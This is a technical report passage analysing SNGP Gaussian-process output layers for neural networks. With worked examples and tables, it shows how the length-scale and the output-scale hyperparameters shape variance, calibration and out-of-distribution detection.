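The factor p_i(1 − p_i) makes this variance depend on the model's predicted probabilities as well as on where the training inputs lie, whereas the variance in GP regression depends only on where the inputs lie. A training example with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, but one with a predicted probability of 0.99 has a weight of only 0.0099. If 100 training examples lie at the same point and σ² = 1, the variance there is 1/(1 + 100p(1 − p)), which is 0.04 for p = 0.5, 0.50 for p = 0.99 and 0.99 for p = 0.9999 (calculated for this report).

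So a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly can have nearly as much variance on its training data as anywhere else. More data helps, but even 5,000 examples at that point would lower the last figure only to 0.67. The variance is still lowest near the data, so a ranking based on it may still hold, but the variance's effect on the probabilities can become negligible.

### Many classes

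With more than two classes, the exact curvature matrix covers all the classes' weights together. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and D = 1,024, it would have about 10¹² entries. The NeurIPS paper of 2020 keeps a separate precision matrix for each class, with the weight p_ik(1 − p_ik) for example i and class k, and ignores the interactions between classes. That still leaves about a billion entries. For tasks with many classes, the 2022 paper uses one shared matrix:

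Λ = I + Σ_i p_i\*(1 − p_i\*) φ_i φ_iᵀ

where p_i\* is the largest class probability for example i. This takes about a million entries.

By this report's own calculation, the shared matrix is an upper bound on each class's precision matrix, so its inverse is a lower bound on the class's covariance matrix. Liu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the covariance. If p\* is at least 0.5, every other class has a probability of at most 1 − p\*. If p\* is below 0.5, every other probability is at most p\*. In both cases, p\*(1 − p\*) is at least as large as p_k(1 − p_k) for every class k. The difference can be large for classes that are very unlikely for a given example. If p\* = 0.9 and another class has probability 0.0001, their weights are 0.09 and about 0.0001, so the shared matrix gives the example about 900 times too much weight for the second class. Far from the data, the difference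 disappears because the training examples hardly affect the variance there.

TensorFlow's *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP*, the tutorial for the official implementation, also uses one variance for all classes, because a separate variance for each class is hard to scale. Sharing the variance rescales all the logits by the same factor, so it can change the model's confidence without changing which class it predicts.

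### From variance to probability

The model now has a mean m and a variance v for each logit and needs a class probability. For two classes, this is the average of 1/(1 + exp(−g)) over a normal g with mean m and variance v, and this average has no exact formula. The mean-field formula approximates it by

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

The constant π/8 comes from replacing the logistic curve with Φ(λg), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal number Z. The slopes of the two curves at zero are 1/4 and λ/√(2π), which match if λ² = π/8. The average of Φ(λg) is the probability that Z − λg is at most 0. Since Z − λg is normal with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, that probability is exactly Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²v)). Changing back to the logistic curve gives the formula. TensorFlow's tutorial mentions another common choice, 3/π² (about 0.30, compared with 0.39 for π/8), which comes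 from matching the variances of the two curves rather than their slopes.

With a logit of 4, the formula gives a probability of 0.982 for v = 0, 0.967 for v = 1, 0.858 for v = 10 and 0.653 for v = 100 (calculated here). If the logit stays high, the variance must therefore be large to lower the confidence much.

With more classes, SNGP divides every logit by √(1 + πv/8) and then applies softmax. This approximation is rougher because the gap between two logits with independent errors, each with variance v, has variance 2v, but the formula uses v. For a gap of 4 and v = 10, the formula gives a probability of 0.858 instead of 0.793 (calculated for this report). The alternative is to draw random logits from the normal distribution, apply softmax to each draw and average the results. This takes little extra compute because only the last step is repeated. The NeurIPS paper did this with 10 draws,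 and the 2022 paper used the formula after finding that the two methods performed similarly.

The conversion to probabilities also makes the uncertainty depend on the decision boundary again. In the NeurIPS paper's two-dimensional experiments, uncertainty computed from the probabilities followed the boundary more closely than the variance did. The paper suggests that the variance might be the better measure for both calibration and OOD detection.

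### The algorithm and what it costs

Let d be the length of h(x). The costs below are approximate numbers of operations, beyond those of the hidden layers.

1. Draw W and b at random and freeze them. This takes Dd random numbers for W and D for b.
2. At each training step, compute φ(x) and the logits for a batch of examples, then update β and the hidden layers by gradient descent. The features cost Dd per example and the logits D per class.
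3. After each update, apply spectral normalization to the hidden layers, so that h roughly preserves distances.
4. In the last epoch (pass through the training data), start with Λ = I and add p(1 − p)φφᵀ for each example, at a cost of D² per example.
5. After training, invert Λ once, at a cost of about D³.
6. For a new input, compute φ(x) and the logits, at the same cost as in step 2.
7. Compute the variance φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x), which costs D².
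8. Divide the logits by √(1 + πv/8) and apply softmax, at a cost proportional to the number of classes.

Strictly, the hidden layers should stay fixed during step 4, since Λ otherwise mixes features from slightly different networks. Liu and colleagues found that letting the layers change made no significant difference, probably because the features have stopped changing much by then.

For n training examples, steps 4 and 5 take about nD² + D³ operations. With CIFAR-10 and D = 1,024, that is about 5 × 10¹⁰, roughly 2,300 times fewer than the n³ the exact method needs (calculated for this report). Prediction is also fairly fast. In the NeurIPS paper's tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network took 3.91 milliseconds per image, SNGP took 6.25, and an ensemble of ten networks took 38.10.

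### What happens far from the data

The feature form of the posterior is convenient for computing, but the kernel form shows more clearly how distance enters. Let Φ now be the table whose rows are the training features φ_i, and R the diagonal matrix of the weights p_i(1 − p_i), so that Λ = I + ΦᵀRΦ. A standard matrix identity, due to Woodbury, gives

Λ⁻¹ = I − Φᵀ(R⁻¹ + ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φ

Multiplying by φ(x) on both sides turns every product of features into an approximate kernel value:

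v(x) = φ(x) · φ(x) − k\*ᵀ(K + R⁻¹)⁻¹k\*

Here K = ΦΦᵀ is the kernel table for the training examples, and k\* lists the kernel values between x and each training example. The formula is the same as the variance formula of an exact GP, except that example i has noise variance 1/(p_i(1 − p_i)) instead of s². This noise variance is at least 4, and it is 101 for an example classified with probability 0.99.

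The mean has a kernel form too. At the peak of the posterior, the derivative of the loss with respect to β is zero, so β = Σ_i (y_i − p_i)φ_i and

m(x) = Σ_i (y_i − p_i) k(x, x_i)

Liu and colleagues derive both limits from the squared-loss formulas and note that they carry over to classification. The classification formulas here were derived for this report. As h(x) moves away from all the training features, the kernel values approach zero, as they do in an exact GP. The mean of every logit then also approaches zero, and the variance rises to φ(x) · φ(x), which is approximately σ². The formula for the mean relies on the penalty ½‖β‖², which the NeurIPS experiments set to zero. Without this penalty, the logits far from the training data depend on the weights that training reaches.

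In the next example, calculated for this report, 100 cats share one point in feature space and 100 dogs share another, 20 length-scales away, with σ² = 1. At the peak of the posterior, the logit at the cats' point is 3.36. The table gives values along a line from the cats directly away from the dogs.

| Distance from the cats, in length-scales | Mean | Variance | Confidence | Confidence if v were 0 |
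|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.36 | 0.24 | 0.961 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.72 | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.595 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.9999 | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.0000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Nearly all of the drop in confidence comes from the mean. With σ² = 1, accounting for the variance divides a logit by at most 1.18, which changes the probabilities little unless the output scale is larger. In this example, the variance is mainly useful for distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

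The variance also has a ceiling, so it can't literally be proportional to the distance from the training data, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. Each squared cosine is at most 1, so φ(x) · φ(x) never exceeds 2σ², and training data can only lower the variance from there. For a large D the ceiling is close to σ².

This limit depends on the identity matrix in Λ. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues used a moving average instead, which starts at 0.001 · I and multiplies the old matrix by 0.999 before adding 0.001 times each new batch's contribution. After 5,000 batches, only 0.0000067 · I of the starting matrix remains. If an input's features point in a direction that no training example covers, its variance could reach about 150,000σ² (calculated here). The variance still has a limit, but that limit now depends on the number of batches as well as on σ².

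With either version, the uncertainty stops rising once an input is a few length-scales from the data. In the cat-and-dog example, inputs at 5 and 500 length-scales have practically the same variance and the same even split between classes. The layer can therefore separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it can't rank the unfamiliar ones by distance.

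## How the length-scale sets what counts as far

How far an input must be from the training data before it counts as unfamiliar depends on the length-scale ℓ. The earlier example with one training point (σ² = 1, s² = 0.1) used ℓ = 1. For any ℓ, the posterior variance at distance r is

v(r) = 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²) / 1.1 ≈ 1 − 0.909 exp(−r²/ℓ²)

The table, calculated here, compares three length-scales.

| Distance r | ℓ = 0.25 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 4 |
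|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An input at distance 2 is completely unfamiliar when ℓ = 0.25 but fairly familiar when ℓ = 4. The change from familiar to unfamiliar is quite abrupt. For any ℓ, the variance passes 0.5 at a distance of 0.77ℓ and 0.99 at 2.1ℓ.

### Too short and too long

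A very short length-scale makes every gap between training points count as far from the data. Suppose there are training points at 0 and 1, both with observed value 1, and the other settings are as before (calculated here). With ℓ = 1, the model predicts 1.03 at the midpoint, with a variance of 0.09. With ℓ = 0.25, it predicts 0.25 with a variance of 0.97, even though the two training points agree. New inputs from the training source mostly fall into such gaps. If ℓ is too short, both they and OOD inputs get nearly the maximum variance, so the variance does little to distinguish them.

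A very long length-scale makes the model nearly linear. In one dimension, a function drawn from the prior has a slope with standard deviation σ/ℓ and a second derivative with standard deviation √3σ/ℓ². Over a distance of 0.1ℓ, the slope therefore changes the function by about 0.1σ and the curvature by only about 0.009σ. If all the training data fit within that distance, the model fits a nearly straight line through them and extends it.

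The next example, calculated for this report, has two training points, at −1 and +1, with observed values −1 and +1 and a noise variance of 0.01. To compute the confidence, we treat the predicted value as the logit gap between two classes and apply the mean-field formula.

| Input | Mean, ℓ = 1 | Variance | Confidence | Mean, ℓ = 10 | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
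| 3 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.95 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.06 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With ℓ = 10, confidence rises with distance from the data, as it does in a ReLU network, and is still 0.98 at ten times the range of the training inputs. It falls back towards 0.5 only at distances of several length-scales. A Gaussian process output layer therefore does not protect against overconfidence at distances that are small compared with ℓ.

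The length-scale also resembles the bandwidth in kernel density estimation, a method that estimates how common an input is by placing a bump on each training point and adding the bumps up. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) points out the resemblance for GP regression with an RBF kernel. It is easy to derive when the noise variance is large compared with the kernel values. The matrix (K + s²I)⁻¹ is then close to I/s², and the variance becomes

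v(x) ≈ σ² − (σ⁴/s²) Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / ℓ²)

The sum is proportional to a density estimate with Gaussian bumps of standard deviation ℓ/√2. So ℓ sets how much we smooth the training data before checking whether a new input lies among them. According to the paper, this analogy doesn't hold for the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, which looked less suited to OOD detection in the paper's experiments.

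### Only the ratio to the features matters

If we multiply all the features and the length-scale by the same number a, the kernel doesn't change:

exp(−‖ah − ah'‖² / 2(aℓ)²) = exp(−‖h − h'‖² / 2ℓ²)

The random features depend on h(x) only through h(x)/ℓ, because the entries of W have standard deviation 1/ℓ. A network with ℓ = 2 and features h gives exactly the same logits and variances as one with ℓ = 1 and features h/2. So we can't tell whether a length-scale of 2 is long or short without knowing how large the features are.

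This may explain why Liu and colleagues found performance "not very sensitive" to the length-scale. They recommend ℓ = 2.0 in most cases and suggest tuning only the spectral norm bound c and the kernel amplitude σ. They attribute the low sensitivity to the hidden layers, which can adapt to the kernel during training, unlike the fixed inputs of a classic GP. They say this in an appendix on hyperparameters, without giving figures for other values of ℓ.

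The penalty on the output weights gives training a reason to adapt (worked out here). Suppose two examples from different classes are a distance δ apart in feature space, and the model needs a difference of g between their logits. The random features of the two examples differ by a vector whose squared length is about 2σ²(1 − exp(−δ²/2ℓ²)), so the penalty must satisfy

½‖β‖² ≥ g² / (4σ²(1 − exp(−δ²/2ℓ²)))

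For g = 4 and σ² = 1, the smallest possible penalty is 802 at a distance of 0.1ℓ, 10.2 at ℓ, 4.6 at 2ℓ and 4.0 at 3ℓ. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss a lot by moving the classes two or three length-scales apart, but hardly at all by moving them further. The experiments in the NeurIPS paper had no such penalty, but reaching large output weights still takes more training steps.

It is harder to recover from a length-scale that is too short. The kernel's slope with respect to distance is (δ/ℓ²) exp(−δ²/2ℓ²) in size when σ² = 1. This is 0.1/ℓ at a distance of 0.1ℓ, but only 2 × 10⁻²¹/ℓ at 10ℓ. Two cats that start ten length-scales apart therefore have practically no influence on each other, and training has little to pull them together. (This is for an exact kernel, and a finite number of random features behaves differently at long range.)

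Even when training adapts the features, it doesn't settle how uncertain the model will be on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training data are one cat and one dog, with σ² = 1 and s² = 0.1, and a fox's features lie halfway between theirs. If the cat and the dog are 3 length-scales apart, the variance at the fox is 0.81. If they are 30 apart, it is 1.00. The penalty above is almost the same in both cases, so the training loss barely differs (calculated here). If accuracy barely changes with the length-scale, that is therefore only weak evidence that OOD detection barely changes too.

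### When the features cannot adapt

With frozen features from a pretrained network, nothing can compensate for a poor choice of ℓ. The right value also depends on how the features were prepared. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies random Fourier features to the frozen features of a trained classifier, after first scaling each feature vector to length 1. It then fits a nonlinear subspace to the training features and flags an input as unfamiliar if the subspace reconstructs its features poorly.

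Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. SNGP's default of ℓ = 2 would give unrelated (perpendicular) vectors a kernel value of 0.78, and exactly opposite vectors 0.61. In the one-point example, the variance could then never exceed 0.67 (calculated here). For unrelated vectors to count as far apart, the length-scale would need to be well below 1.

Fang and colleagues rescale the vectors because unfamiliar inputs often have features of a very different size from familiar ones. Their method subtracts the mean of the training features from every input's features, which is misleading when the sizes differ. This reason doesn't apply to a GP layer, which doesn't subtract a mean. A difference in size could even be useful there, because it adds to the distance from the training data.

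*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related network, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which scores each class by an RBF kernel between an input's transformed features and a centre for that class. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that, in practice, training DUQ required balancing the length-scale, the learning rate and the momentum with which the centres move. The researchers therefore began with a pretrained feature extractor, and managed to train the whole network only after careful tuning.

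Training the whole network raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.836 to 0.887. But the reported spreads were 0.040 and 0.063, so the gain could be due to chance. DUQ also multiplies the features by a trainable weight matrix for each class before comparing them with the centres, so it can rescale even frozen features. An SNGP layer on frozen features has no such matrix, so it should depend more on ℓ.

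Tight limits on the hidden weights can have a similar effect. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If that correction can stretch distances by at most a factor of 0.9, three blocks can stretch them by at most 1.9³ ≈ 6.9. If two classes are 0.1 apart in input space and ℓ = 2, their features can be at most 0.69 apart, about a third of a length-scale. The smallest penalty for a logit difference of 4 is then 70, compared with 4 when the features are many length-scales apart. Reducing ℓ to 0.2 would bring the smallest penalty back to about 4 (worked out here).

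Liu and colleagues used a much looser bound of c = 6 for their image networks. For their language model, they set c = 0.95 but applied it to only one dense layer. They note that batch normalization and dropout can change a layer's spectral norm in unexpected ways. The networks in which they observed the insensitivity therefore had considerable freedom to rescale their features, and it may not hold for tightly constrained networks.

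### Layer-normalized features in high dimensions

Layer normalization fixes the size of the features directly. In its basic form, it subtracts the mean of an input's d features and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every feature vector a length of √d. The squared distance between two such vectors is

‖h − h'‖² = 2d(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared distance is close to 2d. For d = 640 it is about 1,280. With ℓ = 2, their kernel value is exp(−1,280/8) = e⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. With ℓ = √(640/2) ≈ 17.9, it is e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

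The table, calculated for this report, gives kernel values for d = 640 and σ² = 1. The last column gives the variance at a new input with 500 training examples and s² = 0.1, assuming the new input and the training examples are all unrelated to one another.

| Length-scale | Similar pair (cos θ = 0.9) | Unrelated pair | Opposite pair | Variance at an unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 1.00 |
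| 17.9 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 35.8 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

With ℓ = 2, even a pair with a cosine of 0.9 counts as unrelated. A kernel value of 0.5 requires a cosine of 0.996, so training would have to pack each class into an extremely tight cluster before the examples could inform one another. This may be possible, since training can still change the directions of the features, though no longer their size.

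A long enough ℓ causes the opposite problem. Every possible input counts as close to the training data, because no two layer-normalized vectors can be more than 2√d apart, about 51 for d = 640. With ℓ = 100 and one training point, the variance can't exceed 0.30 anywhere. Even the third row's length-scale of 35.8 is doubtful for OOD detection. It is the typical distance between unrelated examples, and the common rule of thumb of setting ℓ to the median distance between training points would give roughly the same value here.

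Layer normalization also discards the size of the features, so h and 10h become the same vector. Far out along a ray, the features of the ReLU networks in Hein's theorem grow linearly in a fixed direction, so the normalized features approach a fixed point. Unless that point is far from the training features, the variance stays low however far the input moves (worked out here).

*Source code for fortuna.model.utils.random_features*, from AWS Fortuna, an open-source library for uncertainty estimation, describes a length-scale of √(d/2) but doesn't use it by default. A comment in the code describes drawing the projection weights with variance 2/d, which amounts to multiplying the inputs by √(2/d). The line that would apply this scaling is commented out, and the active default is a standard deviation of 1. According to the comment, the scaling "empirically leads to better performance for neural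 network inputs", but it cites no results. One possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that the scaling keeps the kernel value of an unrelated pair near e⁻² for any d, if the features have entries of about unit size.

Layer normalization is optional in AWS Fortuna and off by default. *URL* (2023), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates, treats it as a hyperparameter of SNGP. Liu and colleagues found that adding layer normalization made little difference to performance. They compare it to automatic relevance determination, in which each feature has its own length-scale. By the rescaling rule, multiplying feature j by a_j is the same as giving it the length-scale ℓ/a_j, so the comparison holds if the normalization has a trainable multiplier for each feature. Fortuna's version has no such multipliers by default and only fixes the overall size of the features.

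### Length-scales in use

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library that includes an implementation of SNGP. The implementation draws the projection weights with a standard deviation of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, which correspond to length-scales of 1 and 20. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The ImageNet feature vectors are probably longer. The benchmark uses a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, which has 2,048 features, and √(2,048/2) is 32, not far from 20. Several of the other methods in the benchmark also start from pretrained weights on ImageNet, and features that already have a size before training would be another reason to adjust ℓ.

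DUQ's kernel divides the squared distance by n, the number of dimensions of the class centres. A stated length-scale of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 0.1√n in the notation used here, or 2.3 for the CIFAR-10 model, where n = 512.

| Implementation | Stated setting | Equivalent ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP, Liu and colleagues | length-scale 2.0 | 2 |
| AWS Fortuna, active default | standard deviation 1.0 | 1 |
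| AWS Fortuna, disabled option | variance 2/d | √(d/2) |
| SNGP for CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues | standard deviation 1.0 | 1 |
| SNGP for ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues | standard deviation 0.05 | 20 |
| DUQ for CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues | length-scale 0.1 | 2.3 |

These length-scales can't be ranked from strict to lenient without knowing how large each network's features are. DUQ's 0.1 and SNGP's 2.0 are nearly equal when converted to the same formula, but this means little because the models measure distance between different features. Fortuna's code also makes its length-scale a trainable parameter, so gradient descent can adjust it even when the features are frozen, though only to fit the training labels.

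### Choosing a value

The simplest method is to choose the length-scale with the best accuracy on validation data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did this for DUQ. They searched values up to 1 and chose 0.1 for both clothing images (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that this might not be the best value for OOD detection. During the search they switched off DUQ's gradient penalty, which controls how fast the kernel values change with the input, so the best length-scale with the penalty on could be different.

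Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. In the example with training points at −1 and +1, the models with ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 10 assign the same label to every input, but at an input of 10 the first has a confidence of 0.50 and the second 0.98. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observed that the length-scale also had no effect on accuracy on two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, but it had to be between 0.05 and 0.5 for the uncertainty to look right.

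Validation loss is more informative because it also penalises wrong confidence. Liu and colleagues used it to tune c and σ, and ℓ could be tuned the same way. But it measures confidence only on familiar inputs. Choosing ℓ this way for OOD detection assumes that new inputs become unfamiliar at the same distance over which labels change within the training data.

The traditional choice for Gaussian processes is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gives to the observed training values. For regression with zero mean, its logarithm is

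−½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term favours kernels that fit the observed values, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. The method needs no validation data, but it assumes that the prior describes the problem reasonably well.

In the same two-point example, the marginal likelihood is about e³¹ times higher for ℓ = 1 than for ℓ = 10, because a rise of 2 over a distance of 2 is very unlikely under the smooth prior that ℓ = 10 implies. But it is 1.16 times higher for ℓ = 0.25 than for ℓ = 1 (both ratios calculated here), because two points with opposite values are no evidence that nearby inputs behave alike. When the features are trained too, the marginal likelihood depends only on h/ℓ, so it can't determine ℓ separately from the size of the features.

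The most direct way to choose the length-scale is to pick the value that gives the best detection on a sample of OOD data. This assumes that the sample resembles the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive later. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried this for the weight of DUQ's gradient penalty, though not for the length-scale. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, they chose the weight using NotMNIST, a set of letter images, and then tested the model on MNIST digits.

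A weight of 0.05 had the highest AUROC on both sets, 0.946 for letters and 0.955 for digits, and van Amersfoort and colleagues considered the strategy reasonable. However, a weight of 0.5 tied for the highest score on letters but scored only 0.932 on digits, the lowest result in the comparison. Choosing by the letter scores alone could therefore have led to either the best or the worst setting for digits. Van Amersfoort and colleagues caution that one OOD dataset isn't always a good substitute for another. For CIFAR-10, they chose the weight by how well the model's uncertainty identified its mistakes on validation data. This method requires no OOD data, but it assumes that the same settings work best for detecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs.

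Few published studies appear to test how OOD detection changes with the length-scale ℓ. The DUQ paper names ℓ and the penalty weight as its two most important hyperparameters, but its table of AUROC results varies only the penalty weight. Its evidence on ℓ is validation accuracy and the two-moons pictures. A useful sweep for SNGP would vary ℓ with both frozen and trainable features, and report the distances between features alongside the AUROC. If the rescaling explanation is right, the results should depend strongly on ℓ when the features are frozen and only weakly when they are trainable.

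## How the output scale limits uncertainty

The output scale σ² limits how uncertain the model can be far from the training data, while the length-scale sets how far away an input must be to count as unfamiliar. A GP's prior variance is σ², and training data can only lower it, so the variance at any input is at most σ². With random features, this limit is approximate.

How much uncertainty σ² = 1 allows depends on the size of the logits. A logit of 4 with a variance of 1 is four standard deviations above zero, so the model still assigns one class a very high probability.

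### Two routes to an undecided prediction

Liu and colleagues take the mean-field formula from *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (Lu, Ie and Sha, 2020). The formula divides the mean logit m by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance. With two classes, the probability gets close to 0.5 if the mean returns to zero or if the variance becomes large enough to bring the quotient close to zero. For a given mean, σ² matters only in the second case, because zero divided by any of these values is still zero.

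The table, worked out here, gives the probability far from the data, where v = σ².

| Mean logit | No variance | σ² = 1 | σ² = 10 | σ² = 100 | σ² = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

We can also solve the formula for the output scale that keeps the confidence at or below some level p:

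σ² ≥ (8/π) · ((m / ln(p/(1 − p)))² − 1)

To keep the confidence at 0.6 or less, σ² must be at least 245 for a logit of 4 and about 1,550 for a logit of 10.

In the earlier example with 100 cats and 100 dogs, the mean logit was almost zero at a distance of three length-scales from the data, so σ² = 1 was enough. The second route matters when the mean logit stays high, which can happen with a finite number of random features or without a penalty on the output weights.

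### A temperature that depends on the input

Liu and colleagues compare σ to the constant divisor T in temperature scaling. Let u(x) be the base variance, meaning the variance at x when σ² = 1. If we multiply it by σ², SNGP divides the logits at x by

T(x) = √(1 + πσ²u(x)/8)

For large σ this is about 0.63σ√u(x), so doubling σ roughly doubles every divisor, just as doubling T would.

Unlike the single temperature used in temperature scaling, T(x) varies between inputs. With σ² = 100, it is 1.6 for a familiar input with a base variance of 0.04 and 6.3 for an unfamiliar input with a base variance of 1. If both have a logit of 4, their confidences are 0.92 and 0.65, whereas temperature scaling with T = 1.6 gives 0.92 for both (calculated for this report). This advantage disappears if the base variance is nearly the same everywhere, as it can be when a network fits its training labels almost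 perfectly. T(x) is also never below 1, so σ can reduce overconfidence but can't correct underconfidence.

Liu and colleagues report that calibration is sensitive to σ, but that σ generally has little effect on OOD detection. They recommend choosing σ by minimising a proper scoring rule on a small held-out set of familiar inputs, and they used the log loss in their experiments. They advise against using the training data because a large network overfits it, which makes the variance estimates unreliable.

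### When the ranking changes

Liu and colleagues suggest that σ has little effect on OOD detection because multiplying the uncertainty by a constant doesn't change how inputs rank. This is true if the score is the variance itself. But their main results use the largest class probability as the score, which depends on the logit as well as the variance.

Here is a counterexample with two inputs (worked out here).

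| Input | Logit | Base variance | Confidence at σ² = 1 | Confidence at σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

B is a more confident prediction than A at σ² = 1 but a less confident one at σ² = 10, and the order switches at about σ² = 4.1. If every familiar input were like A and every OOD input like B, raising σ² from 1 to 10 would raise the AUROC from 0 to 1. More generally, the confidence ranking of two-class predictions depends only on the size of the logit m when σ² is very small, and on the size of m/√u when σ² is very large.

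Adjusting σ can't change the order of a familiar and an unfamiliar input if the familiar one has both the higher logit and the lower variance. This holds in the cat-and-dog example, where moving away from the data lowers the mean and raises the variance. If most benchmark inputs behave this way, σ would have little effect on OOD detection, as Liu and colleagues say, but not for the reason they give. The exceptions are unfamiliar inputs with high logits, which most need a large variance.

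### Before or after training

So far we have multiplied a finished variance by a constant. Setting σ² in the kernel before training does more. For GP regression, let K̂ and k̂ be the kernel values at σ² = 1. Then

v = σ² (1 − k̂ᵀ(K̂ + (s²/σ²)I)⁻¹k̂)

A larger σ² makes the noise variance s² smaller relative to it, so each observation removes a larger share of the variance. At a single training point the variance is σ²s²/(σ² + s²), which stays below s² however large σ² is. With s² = 0.1, raising σ² from 1 to 100 before training raises the variance at that point only from 0.091 to 0.0999, while the variance far from the data rises from 1 to 100. Training with σ² = 1 and then multiplying the covariance by 100 also gives a variance of 100 far from the data, but 9.1 at the training point (worked out here).

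The value chosen for σ² beforehand can even change how the variances rank. In an example calculated for this report, s² = 1, input C is 0.3 length-scales from a single training point, and input D is 0.6 length-scales from 100 training points that share one location. With σ² = 1, the variance is 0.54 at C and 0.31 at D. With σ² = 100, it is 9.5 at C and 30 at D. The ranking reverses because noise matters less when σ² is larger, so one close observation reduces the variance more than a hundred that are farther away.

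In classification, the mean changes too. The next table, calculated for this report, gives the confidence at three distances from the cats in the earlier example of 100 cats and 100 dogs.

| Distance, in length-scales | σ² = 1 | σ² = 1, covariance × 100 after training | σ² = 100 before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The last two columns have the same ceiling, 100. But setting σ² = 100 from the start effectively weakens the penalty on the output weights, and the logit at the cats' point rises from 3.36 to 7.23. The variance there is 12, compared with 24 when the factor is applied afterwards. The model therefore stays confident about cats and still becomes uncertain away from them.

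The available software makes it easier to adjust the variance after training. In TensorFlow's tutorial, the random features have no adjustable amplitude, so σ² = 1. The layer has an option to leave out their scaling factor √(2/D), which is equivalent to setting σ² = D/2, or 512 with the default of 1,024 features (worked out here). The variance affects the probabilities only after training, when the mean-field formula multiplies it by a factor λ in place of π/8. Multiplying λ by 100 has the same effect on the probabilities as multiplying the covariance by 100. AWS Fortuna's documentation page *Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP)* also describes using this factor to adjust the variance's influence at inference time.

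### Fitting the ceiling to familiar inputs

A drawback of the recommended way of choosing σ is that familiar inputs determine how uncertain the model can be about unfamiliar ones. In an example worked out for this report, every validation input has a logit of 4, and we choose the variance factor σ² after training. The log loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. An out-of-distribution input with a base variance of 1 also has a logit of 4.

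| Accuracy on familiar inputs | Their base variance | Best σ² | Confidence on the OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 118 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 12 | 0.84 |

The OOD input is the same in every row. The model in the first row is already well calibrated on familiar inputs, so the fit removes all the variance and leaves the OOD input with a confidence of 0.98. If we instead chose σ² = 245 to keep the OOD confidence at 0.6, the first row's confidence on familiar inputs would fall from 0.98 to 0.84, well below the model's accuracy on them.

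The amplitude σ that Liu and colleagues selected varies widely between tasks: 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100, 1 for ImageNet, 0.1 for CLINC (a dataset of requests to a chatbot) and 0.001 for DNA sequences. It also depends on the training method. For CIFAR-10, it fell to 7.5 with AugMix, a form of data augmentation, and rose to 30 with an ensemble. Taken literally, these values imply a ceiling σ² for CIFAR-10 that ranges from 56 to 900.

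In the DNA model, σ = 0.001 limits the variance to about 10⁻⁶, which is too small to change any probability noticeably. If this model's confidence can identify unfamiliar sequences, the information must come from its logits.

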